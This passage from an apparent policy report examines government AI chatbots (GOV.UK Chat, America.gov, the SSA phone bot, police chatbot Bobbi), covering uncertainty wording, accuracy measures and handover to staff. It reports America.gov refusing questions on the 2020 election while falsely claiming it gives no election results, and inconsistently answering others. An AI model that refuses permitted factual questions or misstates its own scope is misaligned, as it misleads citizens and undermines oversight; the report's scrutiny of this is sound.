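The cards affected people differently. In the baseline group, those who knew least about language models trusted them most and were the most confident about when to use them. The cards brought their trust closer to that of better-informed people. Only people who already knew more about AI became more confident in their decisions, while people who dislike effortful thinking became less confident. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the cards may have backfired for this last group, but the loss of confidence could equally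 be an improvement if those people had been overconfident.

The trial can't settle this, because it recorded attitudes but not whether anyone followed a wrong answer. It also had no group without a warning, so it didn't measure the effect of "AI can make mistakes" by itself. A benefits office could hardly use the cards unchanged, because participants took 24 minutes on average to finish the study and each card had a five-second delay before they could respond. The more practical lesson is that describing risks in the setting where people will meet them has more effect than describing them in general terms.

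### Whether people open the sources

Links to official pages let people find the right answer as well as doubt the wrong one, but people may not open them. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 64 to 72 per cent of responses in each AI group included a claim to have read the linked sources, but people had clicked a link in only 31 to 35 per cent of cases. Some who made the claim without clicking may have been sincere, since one participant explained that a link's title was confirmation enough if it agreed with the AI's answer.

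First-person hedges led people to do their own internet searches more often. They reported doing so for 34 per cent of hedged answers, compared with 23 per cent of unhedged ones. There was no clear evidence that hedges made them open the supplied links more often.

Gosciak and colleagues favour quoting the policy word for word, so that caseworkers can check it without leaving the page. They are studying whether this improves accuracy. Nava, the company whose chatbot inspired their trial, already provides direct citations. Nava's chatbot answered 85 per cent of the trial's multiple-choice questions correctly, but 76 per cent of a sample that the researchers rewrote as open questions.

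A citation can also confirm a mistake. The main page on Universal Credit would show Leanne the same 55p rule that the chatbot gave, but not the work allowance. A useful link would lead to the exception that might apply to her.

### Why "likely" means different things to different people

Even a well-placed hedge depends on how people read it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an AI answer in a trivia task after different opening phrases:

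| Phrase | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

Few writers would expect a 16-point difference between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure". All the percentages are multiples of four, so there may have been only about 25 judgements for each phrase. Small differences could therefore be due to chance, but the difference between the highest and lowest percentages is much too large for that.

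It also looks much larger than the effect Kim and colleagues found, where people agreed with 73 per cent of answers that began "I'm not sure, but". But agreement overstates reliance, because people who never saw the AI reached the same answer 58 per cent of the time. The trivia task also used invented phrases instead of real AI replies. A full reply, with an explanation and links after the hedge, probably restores some of the confidence the hedge removed.

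Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, review linguistic research on why people interpret expressions of uncertainty differently. People have used or understood "possible" to mean anything from 17 to 89 per cent, with an average of 42. They read the word as a higher probability when the event is common or serious. "Possible" deafness, for example, sounds more likely than "possible" insomnia even if the two conditions are equally common, partly because speakers often soften bad news and listeners correct for it. If a benefits chat told Leanne that she "may have to repay" some money, she could take it as a remote risk or as a polite way of telling her that she will have to.

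Translation adds another source of error. The German *eventuell* means "possibly" but looks like the English "eventually", so a claimant reading in her second language could easily confuse the two. There is less evidence on how readers of different languages react to hedges from AI. Kim and colleagues tested only people in the United States, in English, and warn that their results may not apply elsewhere. Ulmer and colleagues call for research in more languages.

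One review of 53 papers found that most expressed uncertainty only in numbers. Its main proposal is that language models should imitate some of the ways people express doubt. The review also tested five commercial models. Their confidence words ranged from matching the correctness of their answers perfectly to being inversely related to it, so a model's hedge may not help the reader judge whether an answer is correct. Hedging well can also protect credibility in the long term, since confident speakers lose it once people find them wrong, while those who hedged tend to keep it.

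Imitating how people hedge has a drawback: people also hedge to be polite or to avoid blame, and an agency would want only hedges that reflect real doubt. It would be safer to settle on a few fixed phrases, test how claimants understand them, and have software choose among them based on a measured error rate.

Numbers avoid some of this vagueness. According to Ulmer and colleagues, people tend to prefer expressing uncertainty in words but hearing it in numbers. But a figure such as 65 per cent can suggest more precision than the system has, and people who struggle with numbers may misread it. The experimental evidence is mixed. Kim and colleagues cite work in which showing an AI's numerical confidence improved people's performance, while Gosciak and colleagues cite a finding that confidence scores may not help if the person and the AI make similar mistakes. Neither team compared a percentage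 with a verbal hedge.

### Four replies to Leanne

Suppose the chat has a record that Leanne gets Universal Credit but not that she has a child, and 40 per cent of people who ask her question qualify for a work allowance. It could express this uncertainty in four ways.

With a blanket warning:

> Your payment will go down by £330 a month. AI can make mistakes. Check important information.

This would probably change Leanne's behaviour least. The Behavioural Insights Team found that an opening message about the limits of AI had almost no effect on trust, and the more specific disclaimer tested by Bo and colleagues helped in only one of two tasks. If Leanne did check the reply, she would have to guess which part to look up.

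With a verbal hedge:

> I'm not sure, but I think your payment will go down by £330 a month.

The improvement is likely to be modest, based on this evidence. In the medical experiment, when the AI was wrong and used a first-person hedge, people still ended up with the wrong answer in 48 per cent of cases. Those people could also search the web, and their question was yes-or-no, so rejecting the AI's answer gave them the right one. But if Leanne rejects the £330 figure, she still doesn't know whether the true figure is higher or lower. She might turn down a job that would leave her better off than she thinks.

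With a percentage:

> Your payment will go down by £330 a month. There is a 60 per cent chance that this is right.

This would give her a more accurate idea of the risk, if the agency had measured it and she was comfortable with percentages. The results of Steyvers and colleagues suggest that she would judge the reply better but get no closer to the correct amount. The 60 per cent also covers everyone who asks the question, while for a parent like Leanne the £330 is wrong.

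With the missing fact named:

> Your payment will go down by £330 a month, or by less if you are responsible for a child or have a health condition that limits your work. Does either of these apply to you?

None of the experiments on hedges and warnings tested a reply like this, so the prediction is indirect, but it is the most favourable of the four. Participants in the study by Steyvers and colleagues could not turn doubt into better answers because they lacked the relevant knowledge, whereas Leanne knows whether she has a child. The reply also gives people without a child or health condition a firm answer, while a hedge or a percentage would make them doubt a figure that is right for them.

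The final question matters as much as the opening condition. In the SNAP trial, even caseworkers, with or without a chatbot, did worse on questions whose answers depended on the client's circumstances. Leanne should not have to apply the exception herself, so once she replies, the chat should look up her allowance and work out the new figure.

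## What live enquiry services disclose and how often they are wrong

GOV.UK Chat, the UK government's enquiry assistant, can already ask some users for a missing fact before it answers. It is the best documented of the live services because the Government Digital Service, which built it, has published results from two pilots, and a tax charity has tested it. America.gov opened four months later, and reporters compared its answers hour by hour over its first two days.

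### Two pilots and a launch

In the first pilot, 10,136 people asked a web version of GOV.UK Chat 23,838 questions. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions over four weeks in a test version of the GOV.UK phone app. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that the share of answers rated accurate rose from 76 per cent in the earliest benchmark to 90 per cent in the latest. The agency attributes the rise to its data scientists and to advances in the underlying models. The service first used the technology behind ChatGPT and later moved to Anthropic's Claude, according to Trendall's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (2026).

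Some questions in the web pilot also went unanswered because people worded them in a way that the system could not answer with confidence. The team therefore had the system ask a clarifying question when the original was ambiguous. For example, someone who types "can I get help with fees" might mean school, university or court fees. The system now answers 88 per cent of the questions within its scope.

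App users could open the chat from 26 March 2026, but the government did not publicise it until the official launch on 14 May. In those seven weeks, more than 7,800 people asked over 15,000 questions, according to the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). They asked most about tax, driving and transport, and benefits. The launch article says the chat performed as well as in the recent pilot but gives no new accuracy figure.

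These early users may not be typical. The app had 563,000 registered users at launch, so only about 1 in 70 had tried the tool, which nobody had advertised to them. They also averaged about two questions each, which means few had seen the warning often enough to stop noticing it.

### What 90 per cent accuracy measures

Subject experts and automated tools rate an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards of content published on GOV.UK, so an answer that covers only part of the question counts as inaccurate. The Government Digital Service says that inaccurate answers are often incomplete. The 10 per cent therefore includes incomplete answers as well as false ones. Both can do as much harm, as Leanne's first reply showed.

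In other ways, the measure could make the service look better than it is. An answer that faithfully repeats an outdated page would presumably pass. The score also gives every failure the same weight, so leaving out a minor detail counts the same as leaving out a tax bill.

The accuracy figure means little without the answer rate. If 90 per cent applies to the answers that the system gives, then out of every 100 questions within its scope:

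- 79 get an accurate answer
- 9 get an inaccurate one
- 12 get no answer

Suppose the team made the system answer those last 12 as well, and half of the new answers were right. Six more people would get a right answer and six more a wrong one, so accuracy would fall to 85 per cent. An operator can raise either accuracy or the share of questions answered by letting the other fall, so it should publish both figures, as the Government Digital Service has done. Clarifying questions can improve both at once.

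An average can also hide poor accuracy on one subject. In an invented example where a quarter of the questions are about tax, a system that gets 78 per cent of those right and 94 per cent of the rest would still score 90 per cent overall. Tax is among the subjects people ask about most, and a wrong answer there can be expensive.

Sampling error is a smaller worry. The team reviewed answers to 1,338 in-scope questions in the app pilot, and if the 90 per cent figure comes from that review, chance would shift it by only about two points either way. The choice of participants probably matters more. The team recruited them through TestFlight, Apple's system for testing unreleased apps, so they all had Apple devices and were willing to test software. They may well have asked clearer questions than the average claimant would.

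The satisfaction figures are much weaker evidence because they come from the app study's follow-up survey, which had only 45 responses. In that survey, 73 per cent of users found the chat useful and 64 per cent were satisfied, which presumably means 33 and 29 people. Even if the 45 were a random sample, the true share who found it useful could be anywhere from 59 to 84 per cent.

### Three screens before the first question

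New users of the app go through three screens. The Government Digital Service's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) lists what they cover:

1. The purpose and scope of the chat.
2. A reminder that AI can make mistakes, with encouragement to check answers against the sources provided.
3. How the service uses data from conversations.

Each answer then links to the guidance behind it. The user so learns that she is dealing with AI, roughly what it is for, and that it may be wrong. The designers also tried not to overstate what the chat can do, because users had found it more capable than they expected from a government chatbot. That reaction is a warning sign for role disclosure, because a system that writes this fluently about benefits may easily seem able to look up a claim. During the pilots, some people asked for an adviser who could see their personal information, which the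 service could not offer.

The second screen gives a general warning, although the operator has measured the error rate. The designers describe the risk of inaccuracy as "small", but a claimant who knew the rate might disagree. The operator could instead state on the screen that about 1 in 10 answers in tests was wrong or incomplete.

An overall error rate would still not show which answers are doubtful, and it would go out of date each time the team changed the model, which the system's design allows. It could also mislead someone asking about a harder subject than average. Separate rates for each subject would solve that last problem, and the chat could show the relevant one once it had identified the subject of the question.

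The links are more useful than the warning if people open them. Pilot users appreciated how easy it was to check an answer at its source, but the published results do not include how many did so. In the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues, people clicked a link in only about a third of cases.

### A tax charity's questions

The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG) asked GOV.UK Chat a series of common tax questions in May 2026. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) describes three of the answers in detail.

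One answer was good. LITRG asked whether someone with £5,000 in bank interest had to file a tax return. The chat correctly said that the savings threshold for registering is £10,000, added that other factors could still make a return necessary, and encouraged the user to check them.

In another answer, the chat wrongly told LITRG that no capital gains tax would arise if someone gave a house to their sister. The tax authority generally treats a gift as if the owner had sold the asset at its market value. If a woman bought a house for £150,000 and gives it to her sister when it is worth £250,000, she may owe tax on the £100,000 gain, although she has received no money.

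The warning and links would have helped her only if she already doubted the reply, because someone who has just read that she owes nothing has little reason to open the guidance. A separate check of the reply against the page on gifts might have caught the error.

The third answer was partly right. LITRG wrote as a pensioner on £33,000 a year, asking whether she had to return her heating payment. The reply opened with "No, you do not need to give back your winter fuel payment." But the rule depends on total taxable income, with a threshold of £35,000, so just over £2,000 of rent, wages or other taxable income would put her above it. Further down, the reply suggested checking whether her income was above the threshold and linked to the right guidance.

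The Government Digital Service says the chat "does not attempt to provide advice". But a sentence that begins "No, you do not need to" is an instruction to one person about her own money, and most readers would take it as advice. Disclosing the system's role on the opening screen does little good if its answers are worded as though it had a different role.

LITRG judged the chat less accurate on tax than the official figure of 90 per cent, but acknowledged that its own sample was much smaller and covered only tax. Both findings can be right, because a service can be 90 per cent accurate overall and less accurate on one subject.

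### Why the order of an answer matters

The reply about the heating payment contained everything the pensioner needed, but in the wrong order. The order of a reply is part of how it discloses uncertainty. Readers take an unqualified "No" at the start to mean that the matter is settled, and those who stop there miss the condition three sentences later that makes the answer less certain.

Let *q* be the share of people asking this question whose other income takes them over the threshold, and *r* the share who read as far as the condition. If everyone who reads it then checks correctly, a share *q*(1 − *r*) of those asking leave with the wrong answer. If *q* is 20 per cent and *r* is 60 per cent, that share is 8 per cent. These errors might not appear in an accuracy score, because an assessor reads the whole reply and may find it complete. An agency could catch them by also scoring the first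 sentence on its own.

Nobody seems to have measured *r* for a service like this. LITRG's warning of a "real risk" that people read only the first line is an expert judgement. Kim and colleagues put their hedges at the start of each answer and found a modest benefit, so a caveat further down would probably help no more than that.

The obvious objection to putting conditions first is that it makes answers harder to use. People in the pilots praised clear and concise replies, and a pensioner with no other income wants to know that she can keep the money. A reply can do both if the condition is part of the first sentence:

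> No, as long as your total taxable income is £35,000 or less. Your pension alone is below that. Do you have any other income, such as rent, wages or savings interest?

This is barely longer than a "No" followed by a paragraph of caveats, and it also asks for the missing fact. GOV.UK Chat can do that when a question is ambiguous, but the heating question probably did not trigger the feature because its wording was clear. The question was incomplete, which is harder for software to detect than ambiguity and at least as important in benefits and tax.

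Showing text sooner could make the problem worse. An answer takes 10.7 seconds on average, and users were more satisfied when the Government Digital Service simulated faster ones. The team is considering streaming, which shows the beginning of an answer before the system has written the rest. The pensioner would then see "No" before the system had written the sentence about the threshold, and might put her phone away. The team notes that streaming would require redesigning some safety checks. A sensible addition would be a rule that hides the first sentence until the system has written its conditions.

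### America.gov's first two days

According to its homepage, America.gov uses AI to give simple answers from official government sources. The site links to the pages behind each answer. It is run by the General Services Administration (GSA), the agency that manages much of the federal government's property and technology. According to Stan (2026), in *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics*, the White House's National Design Studio built the site, which uses Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok.

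The site opened on 29 September 2026. That day it answered questions about the 2020 presidential election, and its answers contradicted President Trump, who disputes the result. Soon afterwards it began to refuse some of the same questions. The sequence, drawn from Stan, from Lotz (2026), in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, and from The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), was roughly this:

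| When | Who asked | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 29 September | Axios, Associated Press and others | Biden won in 2020; no fraud on a scale that changed the outcome |
| 29 September, during the launch event | Associated Press | The site began to refuse "political questions" |
| 30 September, about 9:15 am | Lotz, of Axios | Refused to say who won |
| 30 September | A colleague of Lotz in Arkansas | Biden won, by 306 electoral votes to 232 |
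| 30 September | AFP | Refused a question about election fraud, but rejected Trump's claim about the "worst inflation ever" |
| 30 September, late afternoon | Lotz | Biden won |

The service refused Lotz's request, saying in part, "I do not provide political commentary, including election results." This role disclosure was false, because the same service was giving election results to other people that day. It also classed an official vote count as commentary, just after stating that the service answers questions about "official information".

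Several innocent explanations are possible. David Nesting, a former deputy chief information officer at the federal personnel office, told Lotz that such questions may be close to the model's threshold for what is too political, so the result varies by chance. Gemini and Grok may also treat the question differently, and America.gov stores some answers for up to two hours. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs an organisation that evaluates AI, agreed that chance could be the cause but said the guardrails might be steering answers towards what the president or his party wants.

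Chance would produce mixed results. If a system refuses a borderline question with probability *f*, two people who ask it get different treatment with probability 2*f*(1 − *f*), which is 18 per cent when *f* is 10 per cent and 50 per cent when *f* is 50 per cent. Chance explains the order of events less well, because several news organisations got answers at first and refusals became common only later. This suggests that something in the system changed, but it doesn't show what changed, who changed it or whether the reason was political. The White House said only that the site "will continue to be updated" to provide accurate information. The GSA did not immediately respond to questions about the guardrails, and the chatbot replied that it could not share its internal instructions.

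### What citizens should know about an official chatbot's limits

Few people will rely on a benefits website to find out who won an election, but the same hidden settings govern answers that people do rely on. A refusal at least shows the user that a limit exists. But if a department instructed its assistant never to mention that claimants can ask for a debt to be waived, Leanne would get a fluent reply about repayment and no sign that anything had been left out.

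Telling people whom a chatbot acts for does not solve this. "America.gov" could mean the design studio, the GSA, the White House or the companies that supply the models, and any of them might have caused the refusals. Citizens need to know which public body decides what the service will answer, because they can complain to that body and legislators can question it.

She also needs to know why she got no answer. If she reads "I found no official page about this", she should look elsewhere. If she reads "This service does not answer questions about elections, under a rule set by the GSA", she learns that the information may well exist and that someone chose to leave it out. The software can give the right message only if its designers distinguish the two cases. Similarly, under the proposed CHAP standard, an agent records its reason whenever it abstains.

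An agency should tell citizens when it changes which subjects its assistant avoids. It could publish a plain list of those subjects with the date of each change, so that anyone who got an answer on Tuesday and a refusal on Wednesday could check whether the rule had changed.

Agencies have a fair reason not to publish the full instructions, since doing so would help people get round them. During GOV.UK Chat's pilots, people made 508 attempts to trick it into giving inappropriate or harmful answers, all of which failed. Publishing a list of excluded subjects would reveal far less than publishing the instructions. GOV.UK Chat's opening screen already goes a small way towards this by explaining the service's scope.

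A harder problem is that a published rule may not describe what the model does. If the system refuses a borderline question one time in three, a published list of refused subjects will be wrong for some users whether or not it includes that subject. The agency would have to ask a fixed set of questions many times, publish how often the system refused each one, and repeat this after every update. These tests are easy to automate, and they would have shown within a day or so whether America.gov's refusals came from chance or from a change to the system.

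The question will become more pressing in 2027, when people should be able to apply for and track services such as Medicare through the site. The president's order gives the White House budget office 90 days to tell agencies how to connect. The order covers online services with more than 100,000 users a year, but excludes tax filing, the Department of War and the intelligence agencies. Because the site's greeting is "Whatever you need from government, start here", people will reasonably expect it to cover tax filing, and the site will have to state plainly that it does not.

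### When the official source may be wrong

America.gov promises answers only from official government sources. For a passport fee, that is nearly as good as a promise of accuracy, because the government sets and publishes the fee. The promise gives less assurance about whether a vaccine is safe, because a government's published answer to that question can be wrong.

Céline Gounder, a doctor and epidemiologist who reports for CBS News, put 37 questions on autism, vaccines and other subjects to the chatbot the day after the launch. *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* (Gounder, 2026) reports that the chatbot got some things right and others wrong. Its health answers cite agencies run by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who said on the day of the launch that AI could give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country".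 But an assistant confined to official pages can hardly give an independent second opinion on what those agencies publish.

An assistant that retrieves from official pages can therefore repeat a page's error to the citizen, with a citation to that page. If an agency rewrites a page, the assistant's answers may change with it, and the user sees only a link to a government site. The usual checks would not catch this because they treat the page as correct. A test of whether the evidence is sufficient compares the question with the retrieved text, and a scoring rule like GOV.UK Chat's compares the answer with published content.

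For questions of fact that the government does not decide, an assistant should say which agency holds the view and when the agency published it, so that readers can weigh the source. For example, "The CDC's page, updated in September 2026, states..." is more informative than "official sources show". The same practice would help with benefits, where the date on a page is often the quickest clue that a rate is old.

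### What each kind of evidence can prove

The two services disclose similar things in different ways, and what is known about their accuracy comes from different kinds of evidence:

| | GOV.UK Chat | America.gov |
|---|---|---|
| Label | "AI" on the opening screens | "AI" on the homepage |
| Stated scope | Questions covered by guidance on GOV.UK | Government services and official information |
| Notice about reliability | AI can make mistakes; users should check the sources | Some answers may be up to two hours old |
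| Sources | Some 80,000 pages of guidance, with links for every answer | About 29,000 government websites, with links behind each answer |
| Evidence on accuracy | 90% by the operator's measure; lower on tax in LITRG's small test | Right and wrong answers among Gounder's 37 health questions |

Only an operator's figures here rest on large numbers of real enquiries, and only the operator can follow them over time. The rise from 76 to 90 per cent is good evidence that GOV.UK Chat improved by the Government Digital Service's own standard, provided that the questions and marking stayed comparable, but weaker evidence of how the chat compares with other products. The Government Digital Service states that it scores higher on government questions than widely used consumer assistants, but does not give their scores. An operator also chooses what to measure and when to publish, and has an interest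 in the result.

Small outside tests give poor estimates of how often a service is wrong. If a tester asks 40 questions and gets 36 good answers, the true accuracy could be anywhere between about 77 and 96 per cent, even if the questions were a fair sample. They rarely are, because experts tend to ask about points where they expect trouble. Yet one wrong answer about a gift of a house is enough to prove that the service can state a false tax rule without a caveat. Small tests also find errors that the operator's score may miss, such as a misleading first sentence.

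Press reports are better evidence of a service's consistency than of its accuracy. A screenshot records what one person saw at one moment, so reporters had to compare screenshots from several people over two days to show that America.gov was treating the same question differently. An average score or a single expert's test would not have shown this. Press reports cannot establish how common the refusals were among all users, or why they happened.

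Public auditors can investigate what outsiders can only guess at, such as who approved a change and whether anyone tested it. *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (McDonough, 2026) reports that in August 2026 New York State's comptroller found New York City had only partly carried out recommendations from 2023 on how government should use AI. This kind of audit examines how a city manages AI, so a city could pass it even if its chatbot gave wrong answers.

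The agency could measure error better by drawing a random sample of the real questions it receives, removing personal details, and having independent reviewers, such as LITRG's tax specialists, mark each answer and its first sentence separately. With 400 answers, a result of 90 per cent would have a margin of error of about three percentage points. Measuring tax and benefits separately would take 800 answers, fewer than the 1,084 question-and-answer pairs that the Government Digital Service reviewed by hand in its web pilot.

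## Handover to staff in live services

In GOV.UK Chat's pilots, some people asked for an adviser who could see their records, but the service had nobody to pass them to. Two services that do pass people to staff have published more about what happens next: the national helpline of the US Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays pensions and disability benefits, and Bobbi, a chatbot that English police forces launched in November 2025. A handover does little good if staff give the wrong answer, and Canada's Auditor General has tested how often call-centre staff get it right.

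### What triggers a handover

Citizens usually have to ask for a member of staff. The US Social Security Administration put an AI phone bot on its helpline in April 2025, and callers who want a person have to say "agent". *How AI Is Changing Social Security Customer Service*, published by AARP, an organisation for older Americans, quotes an exchange in which a caller asked how to estimate a benefit. The bot's first reply recommended the website and did not mention staff. Its second said that people could say "agent" if they could not apply online or wanted survivors' or death benefits. Callers with other problems could easily conclude that they were not allowed to ask for a person.

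The caller in that exchange, former SSA employee John McGing, had phoned on his son's behalf to ask how to prevent overpayments. He asked the same question twice, which is itself a reason to offer a handover. KFF Health News' *Social Security Praises Its New Chatbot* reports that the bot kept giving stock answers to other questions, key presses did nothing, and McGing reached a person only when the bot seemed to malfunction. Software can offer to transfer a caller to a person after the second failed attempt without estimating its own confidence.

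Some requests should go to staff because of their subject. A client of a Philadelphia legal aid group called the Social Security Administration to find out whether it had processed a request to reconsider an overpayment, and the agency's bot talked about railroad pensions and domestic partnerships. The bot answers 74 frequently asked questions, but the answer to this one was in the client's file. An agency knows before launch that its system cannot see files or make decisions, so it can route requests that need either one to staff by topic.

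Signs of danger need a faster response. In *"Bobbi" Six Months On*, Salesforce, which supplies Bobbi's software, describes a 16-year-old whose father was making threats at home. The boy could not risk being overheard on the phone, so he typed what was happening. Bobbi alerted a supervisor and offered the boy a live chat with an operator, who sent officers. Salesforce also says that Bobbi identifies at least one high-harm offence a day.

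That figure counts only the cases the software caught. To find the ones it missed, somebody has to read a large sample of the conversations it did not flag. If one in 1,000 of those involved serious danger, a sample of 400 would have about a two-in-three chance of containing none.

The threshold rule depends on the system's uncertainty, which is the hardest handover trigger to observe from outside. Neither Salesforce nor the SSA's auditors report how many handovers were triggered by uncertainty.

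### How long callers wait for a person

The SSA received about 94 million helpline calls in the year to September 2025. *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (SSA Office of the Inspector General, 2025) records that automation handled 37 per cent of them and staff 35 per cent. Callers abandoned 25 per cent, and the other 3 per cent of calls got a busy signal.

The automated share is probably too high. Until April 2025 the agency counted each automated response as a call, so someone who asked about a replacement card and then about an office's location was counted as two calls. Combining the audit with later figures from the Social Security Administration gives an automated share of 42 per cent up to the end of April and 29 per cent from May to September. The share was 27 per cent between October 2025 and April 2026. The mix of calls may also have changed, but the corrected count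 presumably explains much of the fall.

Waiting times depend just as much on how they are defined. In September 2025 the average speed of answer was 7 minutes, a figure the inspector general confirmed. But it counts anyone who accepts the first offer of a callback as having waited zero minutes. People who stayed on hold until they got through waited 19 minutes on average, and callbacks took about an hour. Those who gave up had waited 22 minutes.

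The service has since improved. From October 2025 to April 2026, staff handled 47 per cent of calls, up from 30 per cent in the same months a year earlier. About a quarter of calls, some 12 million, still ended without help from staff or automation.

A citizen deciding whether to wait needs some of these numbers. The SSA gives callers an estimate of the time on hold if it exceeds five minutes, but does not tell those who choose a callback how long it will take. It also cancels any callback that staff have not made by the end of the day. Frank Bisignano, the agency's commissioner, told legislators that wait times were "discouraging" and might put people off calling, according to KFF Health News. They might, but a person who knows about the wait can call at another time or go to an office. A fair offer would be:

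> An adviser can call you back today, probably in about an hour. If nobody has called by 7 pm, your request will lapse and you will need to ask again.

An agency should estimate the wait when a citizen asks for a person. When Canadian auditors phoned the national tax agency, they waited longer than its website had predicted in more than half of their calls, but longer than the phone system had predicted in only 7 to 21 per cent, depending on the subject.

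CNA reported in August 2026 that Singapore had given an assurance that its test chatbot does not replace helplines. That assurance is of little use without enough staff to answer them. The same applies to Bobbi, which the forces launched as an additional channel. The Canada Revenue Agency (CRA), the tax agency that the auditors phoned, had 5,837 call-centre staff in March 2024 and 3,530 at the end of May 2025. In the financial year 2024–25, its phone system sent 8.6 million calls to automated services without giving the caller the option to speak to a person. The agency has since added staff. A government that gives the same assurance as Singapore could publish what share of the people who ask to speak to a person get to do so.

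### What should travel with the case

Before Bobbi, the two police forces that introduced it received about 400,000 calls a year from people asking for an update on their case. Salesforce, which has an interest in describing the old system as bad, says that call handlers often could not see the case, and that victims of domestic abuse or sexual violence had to repeat their story to a stranger.

Benefit claimants have the same problem. *Social Security Administration Customer Service Challenges* (2026), by the National Coalition of Social Security and SSI Advocates, surveyed 187 people who represent claimants. More than 70 per cent could not usually settle a client's issue in two contacts or fewer. Several said the phone system sent them to a distant office whose staff could not act on the case. One wrote from Vermont that "callers are not getting help once they get through". Representatives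 handle harder cases than most callers bring, so the 70 per cent figure does not apply to everyone. The routing problem probably affects other callers too, because even a complete record does not help an official who has no power to change the claim.

If Leanne asked for an adviser, the handover should include:

- her question and the facts she has given, such as the £600 wage and the child
- what the system told her, with the pages it used
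- the reason for the handover, for example that the system cannot see her claim
- any identity check she has passed
- anything the system has promised her, such as a callback by a certain time

Passing on a completed identity check saves time. Canadian auditors reviewed recorded calls and found that confirming a caller's identity took 5 minutes on average with personal questions, compared with 2 minutes with a code sent to the caller's phone. One 90-year-old was still struggling after 9 minutes. If Leanne has already entered a code in the chat, the adviser should not have to repeat the check.

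Passing the system's answer to the adviser is risky, since the SNAP caseworkers often followed wrong suggestions. The adviser still needs to see it, because Leanne may already have acted on it and somebody has to correct it if it is wrong. Marking the answer as unchecked and placing it below the facts of the case might reduce the risk.

### Why "resolved without a human" is a weak measure

Salesforce's *UK Police Forces Transform Citizen Support with 'Bobbi', an AI Agent* (2025) reports that more than 600 people used Bobbi in its first week and that it resolved 82 per cent of queries without escalating them to an officer. After six months, the company put the share of fully automated contacts at about 45 per cent, which matches the forces' own figure in Rdg.Today, a local news site. On another page, Salesforce says Bobbi resolves 75 per cent of conversations independently.

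These figures may cover different periods or count different things, such as queries in one case and whole conversations in the other. The drop from 82 to 45 per cent is not necessarily bad, since it could mean that people began to bring harder problems or that the forces made it easier to reach staff.

None of the three figures shows how many people got what they needed. Suppose 1,000 people open a chat and 820 leave without reaching staff. If 100 of them gave up and 72 left with a wrong answer, the service helped 648 people, or 65 per cent. Now suppose the agency hides the button for reaching an adviser, and half of the 180 people who would have reached staff leave instead. The "resolved" rate rises from 82 to 91 per cent, but the service has helped no more people. Rewarding managers or a supplier for a high rate therefore gives them an incentive to make staff harder to reach.

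Some of the Philadelphia group's clients found that the SSA's phone bot hung up once it treated their question as answered. A count of calls that ended without staff could easily include these hang-ups as successes.

A conversation that ends without staff does not always save a call. If Bobbi has 200 conversations a day and 45 per cent end without staff, that is about 33,000 a year, but the forces credit it with handling the equivalent of only 14,000 contacts. Part of the difference may be people who would never have phoned. One woman, who had not wanted to bother the police about her son's trouble at school, wrote to thank the forces. Helping her is a benefit, but it does not reduce the number of calls staff have to answer.

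### What to count instead

Satisfaction surveys tend to leave out callers who never reach staff, the group most relevant to handover. In the SSA's post-call survey, 87 per cent of respondents said the agency had resolved their issue on first contact, but callers who dealt only with automation do not get the survey. In Canada, the tax agency's caller satisfaction figure of 77 per cent is based on fewer than 2 per cent of the calls that staff answered.

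An agency would learn more from several measures that fail in different ways:

| Measure | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat contacts about the same matter within a month, by any channel | Answers that did not settle the matter | People who believe a wrong answer |
| Abandoned requests for staff | People who gave up waiting | People who never learned they could ask |
| Time from asking for a person to speaking to one, including callbacks | Waits that count as zero in an average | Whether the person could help |
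| Later corrections, such as amended claims and overpayments | Errors that surface in the case | Benefits that people never claimed |
| Independent marking of a random sample of conversations | Wrong answers nobody complained about | Rare dangers, unless the sample is large |

Repeat contacts are the easiest measure to start with. The Canada Revenue Agency's *Update on contact centres for the 2026 tax-filing season* (2026) reports 25 to 32 million calls a year from 16 to 17 million different callers, or about 1.5 to 2 calls each. The agency attributes many of the repeats to high demand. Some people have two separate questions, so the agency would need to match calls by subject before treating a repeat as a failure.

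Later corrections take longer to appear. Cohn (2026), in *IRS chatbot results may be wrong*, reports the concern that wrong answers from the US tax agency's chatbots could lead people to file incorrect returns. Such an error might surface only when the agency checks the return, long after the chat has entered the statistics as a success. The agency could link the two records, but it first needs sound data on the chats. The Treasury's tax inspector found its chatbot performance data unreliable, according to Bramwell (2026), in *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?*

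### When the person is wrong too

The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025) gives reason to doubt that a conversation with staff is a good outcome, although all these measures count it as one. Between February and May 2025, auditors made 167 calls to the CRA with general questions that did not depend on anyone's account. They also reviewed a sample of 153 recorded calls from the public, most about the caller's own account.

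| Subject | General questions from auditors: accurate | Recorded questions about the caller's account: accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Individual taxes | 17% | 93% |
| Benefits | 56% | 98% |
| Business taxes | 54% | 71% |

The 17 per cent may overstate how often ordinary callers get a wrong answer, because the auditors chose the questions. In the recorded calls, staff were right on 50 per cent of general questions about individual taxes, though that figure probably comes from only about ten calls. The figures for account questions are high partly because the subjects were easier. Almost half of those questions were about the agency's online portal, and others were about the status of an application, which staff can read off a screen.

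The CRA disputes the overall impression. Its *Contact centre accuracy and service representatives training* (2025) reports that staff gave accurate information 92 per cent of the time, based on more than 100,000 recordings a year. But the auditors checked a sample of the agency's evaluations and found them too generous. For business taxes, the agency had rated every call in the sample accurate and complete, while the auditors found 90 per cent accurate and 50 per cent complete.

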